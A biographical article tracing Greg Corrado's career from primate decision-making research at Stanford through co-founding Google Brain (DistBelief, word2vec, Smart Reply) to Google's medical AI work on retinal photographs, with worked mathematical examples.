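# Greg Corrado: From Neuroscience to Google Brain and Health AI

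## Physics, neuroscience and brain-inspired chips, up to 2010

Greg Corrado is an American neuroscientist and computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team, in 2011 and later led the company's research on medical AI. Deep learning means training artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units in layers. Corrado started out studying how monkeys choose, and later helped move deep learning from the laboratory into consumer products and then into clinics.

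Corrado earned a BA in physics at Princeton in 1999. *Greg S. Corrado*, his entry in Neurotree's online family tree of scientific mentors and students, lists him as a research assistant there to William Bialek, a physicist who works on problems in biology. He then moved to Stanford for a PhD in neuroscience under William Newsome, a neurobiologist who studies perception and decision-making in monkeys. His 2007 thesis was on mathematical models of value-based decisions in the primate brain. Thomas Dean, the computer scientist who later hired him at Google, recalls in *Since you asked ... An Abbreviated Personal History* that Corrado also completed a master's degree in computer science along the way.

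### What the monkeys chose, and how

The research concerned an old question in psychology: how does an animal divide its effort between two sources of reward? In 1961 Richard Herrnstein proposed an answer, the matching law. It holds that the share of choices an animal gives to an option equals the share of its total rewards that it has earned from that option:

$$\frac{C_k}{\sum C} = \frac{I_k}{\sum I}$$

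Here $C_k$ is the number of choices of option $k$ and $I_k$ is the income (the number of rewards) from it. If red has supplied 30 of the last 40 drops of juice, the animal should pick red 75 percent of the time. The law describes long-run averages, and psychologists had mostly tested it with fixed reward rates.

*Matching Behavior and the Representation of Value in the Parietal Cortex* (Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome, 2004) examined what happens when the rates keep changing. Leo Sugrue was the first and corresponding author, and both he and Corrado held Stanford Graduate Fellowships. On each trial, a rhesus monkey fixed its eyes on a central cross while two targets, one red and one green, appeared on opposite sides of it. The colors swapped sides at random between trials. When the cross dimmed, the monkey looked at one target and sometimes got a drop of juice.

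A computer allotted drops of juice to the two colors at random and independently. Each drop stayed in place until the monkey chose that color, so the longer a color went unchosen, the more likely it was to yield juice. This is why it makes sense to keep visiting the poorer option, and why matching comes close to the best probabilistic strategy in this task. After roughly 100 to 200 trials, the ratio between the two reward rates changed abruptly and without any signal. The possible ratios were 1:1, 3:1, 6:1 and 8:1. Another rule discouraged simple alternation by withholding juice after a switch of color until the monkey had chosen the new color twice in a row.

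The monkeys matched their choices to the reward rates and adjusted very quickly after each jump in those rates. Their choices even followed runs of luck within a block, when the underlying rates had not changed. An animal that averaged over the whole session could not have done this.

Sugrue and colleagues therefore kept the arithmetic of the matching law but replaced the running total of rewards with a leaky one, in which a reward counts for less as it gets older. Let $r_{\text{red}}(t-j)$ be 1 if the monkey chose red $j$ choices ago and got juice, and 0 otherwise. The local income from red just before choice $t$ is

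$$\hat I_{\text{red}}(t) = \sum_{j \ge 1} e^{-j/\tau}\, r_{\text{red}}(t-j)$$

and likewise for green. The probability of choosing red is then red's share of the two:

$$p_{\text{red}}(t) = \frac{\hat I_{\text{red}}(t)}{\hat I_{\text{red}}(t) + \hat I_{\text{green}}(t)}$$

The model's only adjustable number is $\tau$, which sets how fast the influence of past rewards fades. Suppose $\tau$ is 9 choices, red produced a reward one choice ago and another four choices ago, green produced one ten choices ago, and there were no other rewards. The three rewards have weights of 0.895, 0.641 and 0.329. Red's local income is 1.536 and green's is 0.329, so the model's probability of choosing red is 1.536/1.865, or about 82 percent. The classical law, which counts every reward equally, would give two-thirds. If green then produces rewards on the next two choices, the model's probability for red falls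 to 39 percent.

A larger $\tau$ makes the estimates less sensitive to luck but slower to respond when the reward rates change. To find the best compromise, the researchers simulated a quarter of a million choices for each value of $\tau$, using the same sequence of reward rates that the monkeys had faced. The model did best with $\tau$ at about nine choices, where it collected 93 percent as many rewards as an ideal player who knew the true rates. The values of $\tau$ that best fitted the two monkeys' choices were within a standard error of this optimum, and the monkeys collected rewards only slightly less efficiently than the model.

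That fit gave the experimenters a trial-by-trial estimate of how much the monkey favored each color before it chose, a preference they could not observe directly. They looked for this quantity in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex with activity suited to guiding eye movements. They recorded from 62 neurons, 33 in one monkey and 29 in the other, each of which fired mainly for targets in one patch of the visual field.

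The researchers compared trials with the same picture on the screen and the same eye movement but different recent histories of reward. When the monkey looked into a neuron's patch, the neuron tended to fire faster the higher the chosen color's share of local income. When the monkey looked away from the patch, the relation reversed. The effect was statistically significant in 43 of the 62 cells, and it remained when the researchers accounted for differences in the speed, size and accuracy of the eye movements. In a simpler task with only one target on the screen, the same neurons showed no influence of recent reward, which is evidence against the explanation that recent juice just made the animals more alert.

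Sugrue and colleagues thought it unlikely that the brain computes value in LIP. In their task, value was tied to colors and had to persist from one trial to the next, whereas the LIP signal was tied to locations and started afresh on every trial, building up over several hundred milliseconds. They suggested that LIP turns values computed elsewhere into a plan for where to look. They described the equation as "descriptive, not mechanistic".

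Corrado was first author of the follow-up, *Linear-nonlinear-poisson models of primate choice dynamics* (2005), a reanalysis of the same data. The 2004 model had assumed that the influence of a reward decays exponentially. This time the researchers estimated from the choices themselves how much a reward of each age mattered, using a generalization of a signal-processing technique, Wiener kernel analysis. The title names the steps of the resulting model. "Linear" refers to a weighted sum of past rewards, "nonlinear" to a curve that converts the sum into a tendency to choose, and "Poisson" to the element of chance in the choice itself. In simplified form:

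$$p_{\text{red}}(t) = g\Big(\sum_{j \ge 1} w_j\,\big[r_{\text{red}}(t-j) - r_{\text{green}}(t-j)\big]\Big)$$

where the $w_j$ are the weights and $g$ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1.

The new model differs from the earlier one in two ways. First, the weights on past rewards fall off hyperbolically instead of exponentially, so old rewards count for more. With a constant of nine choices, a reward from 36 choices ago keeps about 2 percent of its original weight under an exponential, but 20 percent under the hyperbola $1/(1+j/9)$. Second, the model compares the two colors by subtracting their local incomes instead of taking a fraction. Incomes of 2 and 1 give the same fraction as 0.2 and 0.1, but the difference drops from 1 to 0.1, so the new model predicts choices closer to 50/50 after a period with few rewards.

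The revised model described the monkeys' choices better and tracked the neural signals more closely. The monkeys' parameters were again close to those that earn the most reward possible with this form of strategy. In the 2005 abstract, the team calls the model "mechanistic", a stronger word than it had used a year earlier. The evidence, from two monkeys, was still that the model fit their behavior and correlated with neural activity.

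*Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports that most studies find undermatching, in which animals choose the better option less often than the matching law prescribes, often at some cost in reward. Corrado returned to the subject years later as the fourth of seven authors on a 2019 paper. In *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues concluded that the deviation comes from an optimal strategy that involves learning over several timescales at once.

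The trade-off in $\tau$ shows how that could work. Suppose red has supplied 80 percent of recent income but only 50 percent over the whole session. An animal that gives the recent figure three times as much weight as the long-run figure will choose red 72.5 percent of the time, which is undermatching. Recent figures are noisy because they rest on few rewards, so giving some weight to the long-run average can improve the animal's choices, even though it looks like a mistake if the recent figure is accurate.

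### From the choice model to the artificial neuron

The 2005 model is also a convenient way into the technology that occupied the rest of Corrado's career, because an artificial neuron performs the same two steps. It multiplies each of its inputs $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results along with a constant $b$, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

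In the choice model the inputs are past rewards and the output is a probability. In a network that processes images, the first inputs are the brightnesses of pixels, and the outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. The nonlinear function is essential here: without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single weighted sum. (The likeness between the two models is one of mathematical form. Plenty of older statistical models share it, and it is no evidence that the monkey experiments led to the engineering.)

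Training a network means adjusting its weights step by step so that its outputs on example data improve. For example, a single unit might have inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.5 and −0.25, and no constant. The weighted sum is 0, which a standard S-shaped function turns into an output of 0.5. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.5. A common training rule changes each weight by a small step size times the error times the input. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.55 and −0.15, the sum rises to 0.25, and the output rises to about 0.56. The computer repeats this with further examples, often millions of times. In a network with many layers, a procedure called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error in the final output.

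Sugrue and colleagues fitted their model of the monkeys' choices by picking, for each animal, the $\tau$ that minimized the squared error between predicted probabilities and actual choices. Training a neural network also means adjusting numbers to reduce error, but the networks that Corrado later worked on had millions or more to adjust instead of one.

### IBM, and a first paper with Google researchers

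After his doctorate, Corrado worked at IBM Research. According to the speaker's biography in Princeton University's *Google Strength Neural Networks* (2014), a notice for a talk he gave there, he worked on the SyNAPSE chip, IBM's part in a program run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. SyNAPSE was an attempt at neuromorphic hardware, which copies some of the brain's organization in silicon. Such hardware has many simple units that keep memory next to computation and communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. The Org's *Greg Corrado*, a business directory page and not a strong source, lists him as a staff research scientist who developed algorithms for the chip.

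The biography in Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Modern AI and the state of interdisciplinary exchange with neuroscience* (2018) also lists large-scale neural simulations among his work at IBM. These simulations model large numbers of neurons on a supercomputer, partly to find out what a brain-like chip would have to do. It is hard to say which results were his. For instance, IBM announced a very large simulation of the cortex in November 2009, but Corrado was not one of the four people who wrote the paper behind it.

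It is also unclear which IBM laboratory employed Corrado. Some accounts place him at the Thomas J. Watson Research Center in New York State from 2009 to 2010. However, Dharmendra Modha led IBM's SyNAPSE work from the Almaden laboratory in San Jose, California, which is much closer to Stanford. The biographies from Princeton, Stanford and Partnership on AI, a non-profit on whose board Corrado sat, list only "IBM Research". He may have worked at Watson, but the claim needs better support.

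By then Corrado was already working with people at Google. Dean, who had left Brown University for Google in 2006, writes that he and Peter Norvig, a senior Google researcher, met Corrado soon after Corrado's PhD. Dean says he hired him to work on "biologically-inspired computer vision using artificial neural networks", but gives no date. Dean and Corrado's first joint paper appeared in 2009, with the Google engineer Rich Washington as second author and Corrado as third.

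In that paper Dean, Washington and Corrado, in *Recursive Sparse, Spatiotemporal Coding*, tried to get a computer to recognize what people are doing in video. Their method, sparse coding, builds up a library of small moving patterns such that a weighted sum of just a few of them can reconstruct any short patch of film. In symbols, it looks for patterns $B$ and coefficients $A$ that make

$$\|X - AB\|^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$$

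as small as possible, where $X$ is the film. The first term is the error of the reconstruction, and the second puts a price on using many patterns at once. Nobody has to label the footage.

Long patterns have many weights and are slow to train, so the researchers built them up from short ones. They began with patterns one frame long, added a frame at each end, trained the new weights while keeping the old ones in proportion to each other, and repeated. They drew on neuroscience mainly when preparing the film, adjusting its contrast to roughly imitate early visual processing.

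They tested the patterns on 599 clips of 25 people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving or clapping. A simple classifier that used them got 81.1 percent right on average. Four earlier methods had scored between 71.8 and 83.3 percent, and the highest-scoring one used more elaborate learning. More surprisingly, the classifier still got 80 percent of the human clips right when it used patterns from wildlife footage, mostly of stampeding wildebeest and stalking leopards. In the acknowledgments, they thanked two researchers working with Andrew Ng, who later co-founded Google Brain with Corrado, for access to sparse-coding programs that ran on graphics processors.

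The paper lists Dean and Washington at "Google Inc." and Corrado at "Stanford University", with a Stanford email address. Google Research's list of his publications, *Greg Corrado*, includes it as a Google publication anyway, so the list is a poor guide to when he joined. In March 2010 the three followed it with a technical report for Brown University, *Sparse Spatiotemporal Coding for Activity Recognition*. The Org dates his employment at Google from 2010, which fits the affiliation in the paper. He collaborated with Google researchers before he joined the company. The Stanford address does not show when he went to IBM, since he may have written the paper before he moved there.

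## Google Brain: its founding, first large networks and products, 2010 to 2016

Thomas Dean had hired Corrado to work on computer vision that imitated biology. In 2011 Corrado took up a part-time project with two colleagues to find out how well neural networks would work if they were far larger than earlier ones. In *Google Brain*, a set of slides from about 2016, he calls it a "3-person project to explore large-scale training of artificial neural networks".

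According to Lewis-Kraus's New York Times Magazine article *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), Jeff Dean, an engineer who had joined Google in 1999, ran into Andrew Ng in a Google kitchen in early 2011. Ng, a Stanford computer scientist then consulting for Google, told him about Project Marvin, a neural network experiment he had recently helped set up with money from X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects. Dean worked on it in his "20 percent" time, the share of working hours that Google expected employees to spend outside their main job. He soon suggested to Ng that they bring in Corrado, who knew neuroscience. Quoc Le, one of Ng's graduate students, joined as the first intern in late spring. By then some engineers were calling the project Google Brain.

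Thomas Dean writes in *Since you asked ... An Abbreviated Personal History* that he helped hire Ng and encouraged Corrado to join the new group, because he himself was set on mapping the wiring of real brains.

The founders give slightly different dates for the start of their work. Jeff Dean told the technology podcast Latent Space in February 2026 that he began working on neural networks at Google in late 2011. Early 2011 is more likely, because the team's first famous paper, which Dean co-wrote, was out by that December.

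Dean knew how to make thousands of computers work on one problem, and he had wanted to do this with neural networks for two decades. Dean (2022) recalls writing his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training them in parallel, convinced that using 64 processors instead of one would be enough for more interesting tasks. It actually took about a million times more computation. Ng brought evidence that larger networks perform better. He has since said that his confidence came from a chart by Adam Coates, a member of his Stanford group, in which performance kept rising as the models grew.

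Corrado brought to Google Brain his training in neuroscience, his work on brain-like chips at IBM and his 2009 research on learning visual patterns without labels. He told Lewis-Kraus that his graduate teachers had covered neural networks only briefly, as a historical curiosity.

Early biographies call Corrado the project's "co-technical lead". At Google, a technical lead decides what a team builds and how, and need not manage anyone. The title therefore means that he shared responsibility for the engineering and research direction, not that he headed Google Brain. In 2016, Lewis-Kraus described Dean as its "de facto" head. Ng left in the second year. The team had fewer than ten people when it moved from X into Google's research organization after a year or two, and more than 100 by the time of Corrado's slides.

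### DistBelief: one network on many machines

The founders first needed software that could train a network across many computers. A network with a billion weights was too big for one ordinary computer of the time, and even a network that fitted would take too long to work through the data. They built DistBelief, which Dean, Corrado and colleagues presented in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012). Google Research's list of Corrado's publications puts him second of the paper's twelve authors. The fourth to eleventh names are in alphabetical order, so his place ahead of them probably reflects a larger share of the work.

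DistBelief could split a single network across machines. In some image networks, each unit takes input only from a small patch of the layer below, so one machine can handle the top left quarter of the picture, another the top right, and so on. Most connections then stay inside one machine, and only units near the borders have to send their outputs to other machines. The speedup depends on how much data the machines still have to exchange. The largest test network, with 1.7 billion weights, ran about 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one. A speech network with 42 million weights ran fastest on eight machines, but only 2.2 times faster than on one.

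The second technique, Downpour SGD, divides the data. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps after looking at a few examples.) Many copies of the network train at the same time, each on its own share of the examples. A group of machines called parameter servers holds the master weights, with each server looking after a portion of them. A copy fetches the current weights, works out from its examples how they should change, and sends the changes back. Then it carries on, without waiting for the other copies. In symbols, a server performs

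$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g(w_{\text{old}})$$

where $w$ is a weight, $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient, meaning the direction and rate at which the error grows as the weight changes. The catch is in $w_{\text{old}}$. The copy calculated its gradient from weights that other copies may have changed in the meantime.

Training can still work when a copy uses an out-of-date weight. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0, the gradient equals the weight itself, and the step size is 0.1. Two copies both read the weight when it is 1, so each sends a change of −0.1. The first change takes the weight to 0.9 and the second to 0.8. If the second copy had waited and read the weight again, it would have sent −0.09, leaving the weight at 0.81. The difference of 0.01 is worth accepting because the copies never have to stand idle, and one broken machine doesn't stop the rest.

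The method can go wrong more easily in real networks than in this example, and Dean, Corrado and colleagues acknowledged that they had little theory showing it was safe there. It worked well in practice, especially when combined with Adagrad, a rule that gives every weight its own step size and shrinks it as that weight's past gradients add up. Dean told Latent Space that he had compared both kinds of splitting in his 1990 thesis and revived them at Google. Both are still standard, but developers of large models have mostly gone back to making the copies wait for each other, since faster chips and connections have shortened the wait.

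### The cat network

The early team put much of its effort into unsupervised learning, which means training on unlabeled data. Ng attributes this focus to a rough calculation by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later joined Google. A brain has about $10^{14}$ connections and lives for more than $10^9$ seconds. If each connection has to learn one bit, the brain must take in about $10^5$ bits every second. Parents can't label things for a child at that rate, so most of what a child learns must come from looking and listening.

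*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Le and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea on DistBelief. The researchers trained a network with about a billion weights on 10 million still frames, each 200 pixels square and from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each. Lewis-Kraus writes that the network was a hundred times larger than any publicized before.

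The network was an autoencoder: it had to squeeze each image into a more compact description and then rebuild the image from it. Each stage of training made this quantity small:

$$\|W_2W_1^{\top}x - x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\epsilon + H_j\,(W_1^{\top}x)^2}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $W_1$ contains the encoding weights and $W_2$ the decoding weights. As in the sparse coding of Corrado's 2009 paper, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalizes activity. $H_j$, the new element, groups neighboring encoding units so that a slightly shifted pattern gets a similar response.

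After training the network, the researchers tested it on 37,000 pictures, 13,026 of them faces, to find the unit that best distinguished faces from everything else. That unit was right 81.7 percent of the time. Answering "no face" to every picture would score 64.8 percent, and the best unit in an untrained copy of the network scored about 67 percent. Another unit detected cats with about 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers calculated which image would activate it most, they got the ghostly cat's face that made the team famous. They had trained the network without labels, but they used labels to find these units, choosing the best from a very large number.

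The researchers then added a classifier and trained the whole network further on a version of ImageNet containing 14 million labeled photographs in about 22,000 categories. The network named the right category 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for the best earlier method. The same network without the YouTube training reached 13.6 percent, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from training a big network on labeled photographs and a third came from the unlabeled video.

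Consistent with that breakdown, Hinton and two students won the annual ImageNet contest by a wide margin later in 2012 using labeled images alone, and most practical work followed their approach. Ng has since said that the team was right about scale but wrong, for that time, about unsupervised learning. In late 2016, Dean told Vanian in *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future* (2016) that unsupervised learning was still far from solved compared with learning from labels. It returned in a different form with large language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text. Developers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself provides the right answer.

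Corrado told New, in *5 Q's for Greg Corrado*, that the cat work was "really a science experiment" and did not lead naturally to any practical use. It was mainly the work of others. Holloway's *Google Brain*, a chapter in an online book, credits the experiment to Ng. Le was the paper's first author and wrote it as an extension of his dissertation work, while Corrado was sixth of eight authors. In 2022 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave the paper an honorable mention in its Test of Time award, which goes to work from ten years earlier.

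### word2vec: meanings as lists of numbers

Tomas Mikolov, Kai Chen, Corrado and Dean moved from pictures to words in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013). Their method, word2vec, gives each word a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The idea of such vectors was more than ten years old, but Mikolov and his colleagues removed the hidden layers that made earlier networks slow, so they could train on far more text.

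In the better-known of their two versions, skip-gram, the computer moves through a text and uses each word to predict its neighbors. Take "the queen wore a crown" and a window of two words on each side. From "wore", the model should predict "the", "queen", "a" and "crown". Every word $w$ has one vector $v_w$ for when it does the predicting and another, $u_w$, for when it is the neighbor. The probability of a neighbor $o$ given a central word $c$ is

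$$p(o \mid c) = \frac{e^{u_o \cdot v_c}}{\sum_{w} e^{u_w \cdot v_c}}$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Training adjusts the vectors to make the neighbors that really occur more probable.

The sum in the denominator runs over the entire vocabulary, which takes a lot of computation. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), by the same four with Ilya Sutskever, introduced a shortcut called negative sampling, in which the model only has to distinguish real neighbors from a few words drawn at random. Suppose the vector for "queen" is (1, 0) and the neighbor vector for "crown" is (0.2, 0.4). Their dot product is 0.2, which an S-shaped function turns into a probability of 0.55 that the pair is real. The pair is real, so the error is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. With a step size of 0.1, the vector for "crown"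 moves to (0.245, 0.4) and the one for "queen" to (1.009, 0.018), and the probability rises to 0.56. For a random pair such as "queen" and "tractor", the same rule pushes the vectors apart. The vectors for "queen" and "king" end up close together, without anyone supplying definitions, because both words occur near words like "crown" and "throne".

More surprisingly, some differences between vectors also carry meaning. Imagine vectors of only two numbers, the first roughly for royalty and the second for femaleness, with king at (0.9, 0.2), man at (0.1, 0.2) and woman at (0.2, 0.9). Then

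$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} = (0.9 - 0.1 + 0.2,\;\; 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.9) = (1.0,\; 0.9)$$

If queen is at (0.9, 0.9) and prince is at (0.8, 0.3), queen is the better match. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in exactly the same direction. Queen's similarity to the result is 0.999, compared with 0.93 for prince. In real vectors, royalty is represented by a pattern across many numbers rather than by a single one.

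The sum in this famous example is only approximate, though people often retell it as exact. The computer picks the word whose vector is nearest to the sum, excluding the three words in the question, one of which would often be nearest otherwise. Mikolov, who had already reported the king and queen example with two researchers at Microsoft, tested the new vectors with his Google colleagues on nearly 20,000 such analogies. Some were about meaning (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and some were about grammar. With skip-gram vectors of 1,000 numbers, trained on 6 billion words using DistBelief, 65.6 percent of the answers were exactly right.

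The follow-up paper also made the method practical for outsiders. Mikolov, Corrado and three co-authors skipped many occurrences of very common words such as "the", treated phrases as single words, and reported that one machine could process more than 100 billion words in a day. All five shared the paper's 2023 Test of Time award from NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. Mikolov was first author on both papers, while Corrado was third on one and fourth on the other, so it is accurate to call Corrado a co-author of word2vec, but "inventor" would overstate his role.

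### Into Google's products

Corrado had a larger personal role in RankBrain, which helps Google Search interpret queries. He told New that Google has never seen a large fraction of each day's queries before, and that RankBrain makes a reasonable guess at what the people typing them are asking. Like word2vec, it represents language as vectors, so an unfamiliar phrase can have a vector close to those of familiar ones. In October 2015 Corrado told Bloomberg that RankBrain had become the third most important of the hundreds of signals that determine the order of results. Google did not say how it measured importance, and Corrado's list of Google publications has no paper on RankBrain, so outsiders have mostly been unable to check that claim.

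Smart Reply suggests short answers to emails. A small network first determines whether a message suits a quick response. If so, a recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time while keeping a running summary, produces candidate replies. In one example from Corrado's slides, the sender asks for documentation for new software, and the suggestions include "I don't, sorry" and "I'll send it to you". Google had announced a similar feature as an April Fool's joke in 2009. It launched Smart Reply in November 2015 in Inbox, its email app, and by February 2016 more than 10 percent of the replies people sent from the mobile app came from Smart Reply. In his announcement, Corrado admitted that an early prototype had suggested "I love you" in response to almost anything, because people write it so often. Anjuli Kannan was first author of the 2016 paper on the system, and Corrado was sixth of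 eleven.

DistBelief depended so heavily on Google's internal systems that, as Corrado told New, there was no way to release it. The team started over with TensorFlow, which lets a programmer describe a network once and run it on a desktop, a cluster or a phone. In November 2015, Google made it free for anyone to use and modify, partly hoping to set a common standard. The paper that introduced TensorFlow lists 40 authors alphabetically, including Corrado.

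His best-documented contribution to neural translation was helping to make the case for it. At a research retreat in February 2016, he and Dean approached Macduff Hughes, the director of Google Translate, and proposed rebuilding the service around a neural network. Hughes guessed it would take three years. According to Lewis-Kraus, a team under Mike Schuster had the new system running for several major languages by November.

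### How much of this was neuroscience?

Some of the early work borrowed from the brain. Le and colleagues presented their search for a unit that responds to faces as a test of an old conjecture in neuroscience, that some cells respond only to one kind of object, or even to one's own grandmother. Most vision networks share weights across the image, but theirs gave each patch its own, which they noted was closer to biology. The same year, Corrado wrote *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* with Thomas Dean and Jonathon Shlens. They argued, with qualifications, that much of the cortex may run similar algorithms on different inputs, and that evolution could enlarge it by repeating the same units. That view would naturally appeal to someone building ever larger networks out of identical parts, but this doesn't show that one project guided the other.

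Google Brain borrowed little else from neuroscience. Downpour SGD solves a problem of computer networks, and nothing in word2vec corresponds to a cortical circuit. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could carry out the usual form of backpropagation, the procedure behind nearly all of this training. Corrado told his audience that Google Brain was "Not a neural simulation project" and that deep learning has only a few points of biological inspiration. Those he listed are general: each unit connects to a small subset of the others, responds to what it receives, and learns to cooperate with the rest.

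His standard of success had also changed. At Stanford, a model of choice had to match the monkeys' behavior and, ideally, the activity of their neurons, while at Google a network only had to do its task. He told Lewis-Kraus that what matters is what a machine "does" and, more importantly, what it "doesn't do yet", not what it "knows" or "understands".

Corrado remained interested in the connection between neuroscience and AI. In October 2018, he returned to Stanford to speak at the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, where he asked what the two fields could still offer each other now that AI was moving toward the practical and "away from the biologically plausible". He also asked whether researchers might study artificial networks for hints about how natural ones work, the reverse of his old approach.

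## The move to health: eye disease, mammography and tests in clinics, from 2016

By the time of his 2018 talk at Stanford, Corrado was working on medicine. TREA, a patent database, lists him as an inventor on "Analyzing health events using recurrent neural networks", a patent that Google received in May 2017. Smart Reply used the same kind of network on emails. Patents usually take a year or more to be granted, so he had probably started working on medicine by 2016.

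Corrado (2017) also gave a talk, *How doctors can help AI to revolutionize medicine*, at TEDMED, a conference on health and medicine. He predicted that AI would add more to the healing powers of the doctors who adopt it than the past century had. Two years later, in Michigan Public's *Google Searches For Ways To Put Artificial Intelligence To Use*, he explained the move to health more plainly. He told the public radio reporter Richard Harris that the same machine learning applies to everyday jobs like sorting email and to the jobs that doctors, nurses and patients face. He said new tools should go through the scientific community first and then the clinical community. He added that if Google ever used its users' own data for health, the patients' wish to use that data would have to drive it.

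It is less clear when he took charge of health AI. An article on Kris Yotam's wiki says he became Head of Health AI in 2016, but also puts his move into medicine in the late 2010s. The 2016 date is probably too early. TEDMED billed him in 2017 as "Principal Scientist" on Google's AI healthcare team. European Internet Forum's undated *Speaker profile* gives him the same rank and says he led "several research efforts". In 2019 Harris called him just "a neuroscientist at Google". Google's own biographies say he led health AI, but they date from 2023 and 2024. *Speaker bios headshots* ranked him as a Distinguished Scientist in 2023, and the next edition added Senior Director. He was a senior member of the health team by 2017 and had led it by 2023, so he could have been appointed at any time in between.

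Corrado sat on the board of Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies, academics and civil-society groups to work on the responsible use of AI. An undated list from the partnership shows 13 board members, seven of them from technology companies. Corrado held Google's seat, and DeepMind, the London AI laboratory Google bought in 2014, had a separate seat.

Google reorganized its health work while Corrado was working on it. In 2018 it created a division called Google Health, and by June 2019 David Feinberg, a former hospital executive, was running it (Google, 2019). DeepMind's health team moved there later that year. In August 2021 Feinberg left to run Cerner, a medical records company, and Google broke up the division. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), Jeff Dean told staff in a memo that the team applying machine learning to medical images would join the group under Yossi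 Matias, a vice president for search and AI, and that a team building a search tool for patient records would report to Dean. MedTech Dive reported that, according to a Google spokesperson, the company wanted to put each team where its projects made the most sense. An analyst told Fierce Healthcare that the breakup ended Google's unified health strategy.

The change seems mainly to have given the health AI group a new reporting line. Its imaging studies continued, and Matias is listed directly before Corrado on two of the 2025 papers discussed below. Google Research's list of Corrado's publications also shows the work expanding into medical language models such as Med-PaLM and AMIE.

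### Retinal photographs

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness. Doctors can treat it, but patients often notice nothing until late, so they need regular screening. A technician photographs the retina, and a trained person grades the picture as showing no disease, mild, moderate or severe disease, or proliferative disease, in which fragile new vessels grow. Many countries have far more people with diabetes than people who can grade the photographs.

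In 2016 Varun Gulshan, Lily Peng and colleagues at Google published a network that graded photographs for eye disease, trained on roughly 130,000 images. Corrado was not an author. TEDMED's current biography says that he "has developed AI systems" for detecting the disease, which gives him too much credit if it refers to this founding result.

Two numbers describe how well such a test works:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{people with the disease who test positive}}{\text{all people with the disease}}$$

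$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{people without the disease who test negative}}{\text{all people without the disease}}$$

There is a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. The network gives each photograph a score, and its designers choose the cutoff above which a result counts as positive. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2016 network's results at two cutoffs for disease serious enough to refer to a specialist. On 9,963 photographs from the United States, the stricter cutoff gave a sensitivity of 90.3 percent and a specificity of 98.1 percent, while the looser one gave 97.5 and 93.4 percent. The looser cutoff therefore misses 25 instead of 97 of every 1,000 people with the disease, but raises 66 false alarms instead of 19 for every 1,000 people without it.

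Corrado also co-authored *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017). The work appeared in a journal in 2018, with Corrado sixth of eight authors. The team used the same kind of photograph to train networks to predict facts about a person that eye doctors did not expect to find in a picture of the retina. The photographs came from 284,335 people in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service. The team then tested the networks on people whose photographs were not used in training.

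| Quantity | Average error of the network | Average error if one always guesses the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.26 years | 7.06 years |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 |
| HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | 1.39 points | 1.67 points |

The networks predicted age impressively well, but their predictions of body mass index and blood sugar were barely better than guessing. Their blood pressure predictions were in between, and leveled off above about 150 mmHg, where accuracy would matter most. The networks were very good at telling men from women. Given a randomly chosen man and woman, they had a 97 percent chance of ranking the pair correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This measure, called the AUC, was 71 percent for telling smokers from non-smokers.

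Poplin and colleagues also predicted heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events within five years. Using only the eye photograph, their network reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.72 for SCORE, a standard European risk calculator. But age alone reached 0.66, and the network can infer age to within about three years, so a good part of its score may come from age, which a doctor already knows. The test group also had only 150 such events, so the margin of error was wide, from about 0.65 to 0.74.

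The team trained smaller networks that also produce heat maps to find out which parts of the eye mattered. Ophthalmologists looked at 100 images without knowing what each network was predicting. The maps for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure tended to highlight blood vessels. The maps for sex tended to highlight the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and those for body mass index showed no clear pattern. The vessel maps make biological sense, but they come from weaker networks than the ones that produced the main results.

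*Predicting Cardiovascular Disease Risk using Photoplethysmography and Deep Learning* (2024), which Google Research lists under Corrado's name, replaced the photographs with the light-based pulse signal that most smartphones can record. This time the researchers supplied age, sex and smoking status directly. The resulting score ranked people's ten-year risk about as well as one that also needs weight, height and blood pressure (71.1 against 70.9 percent on a measure like the AUC).

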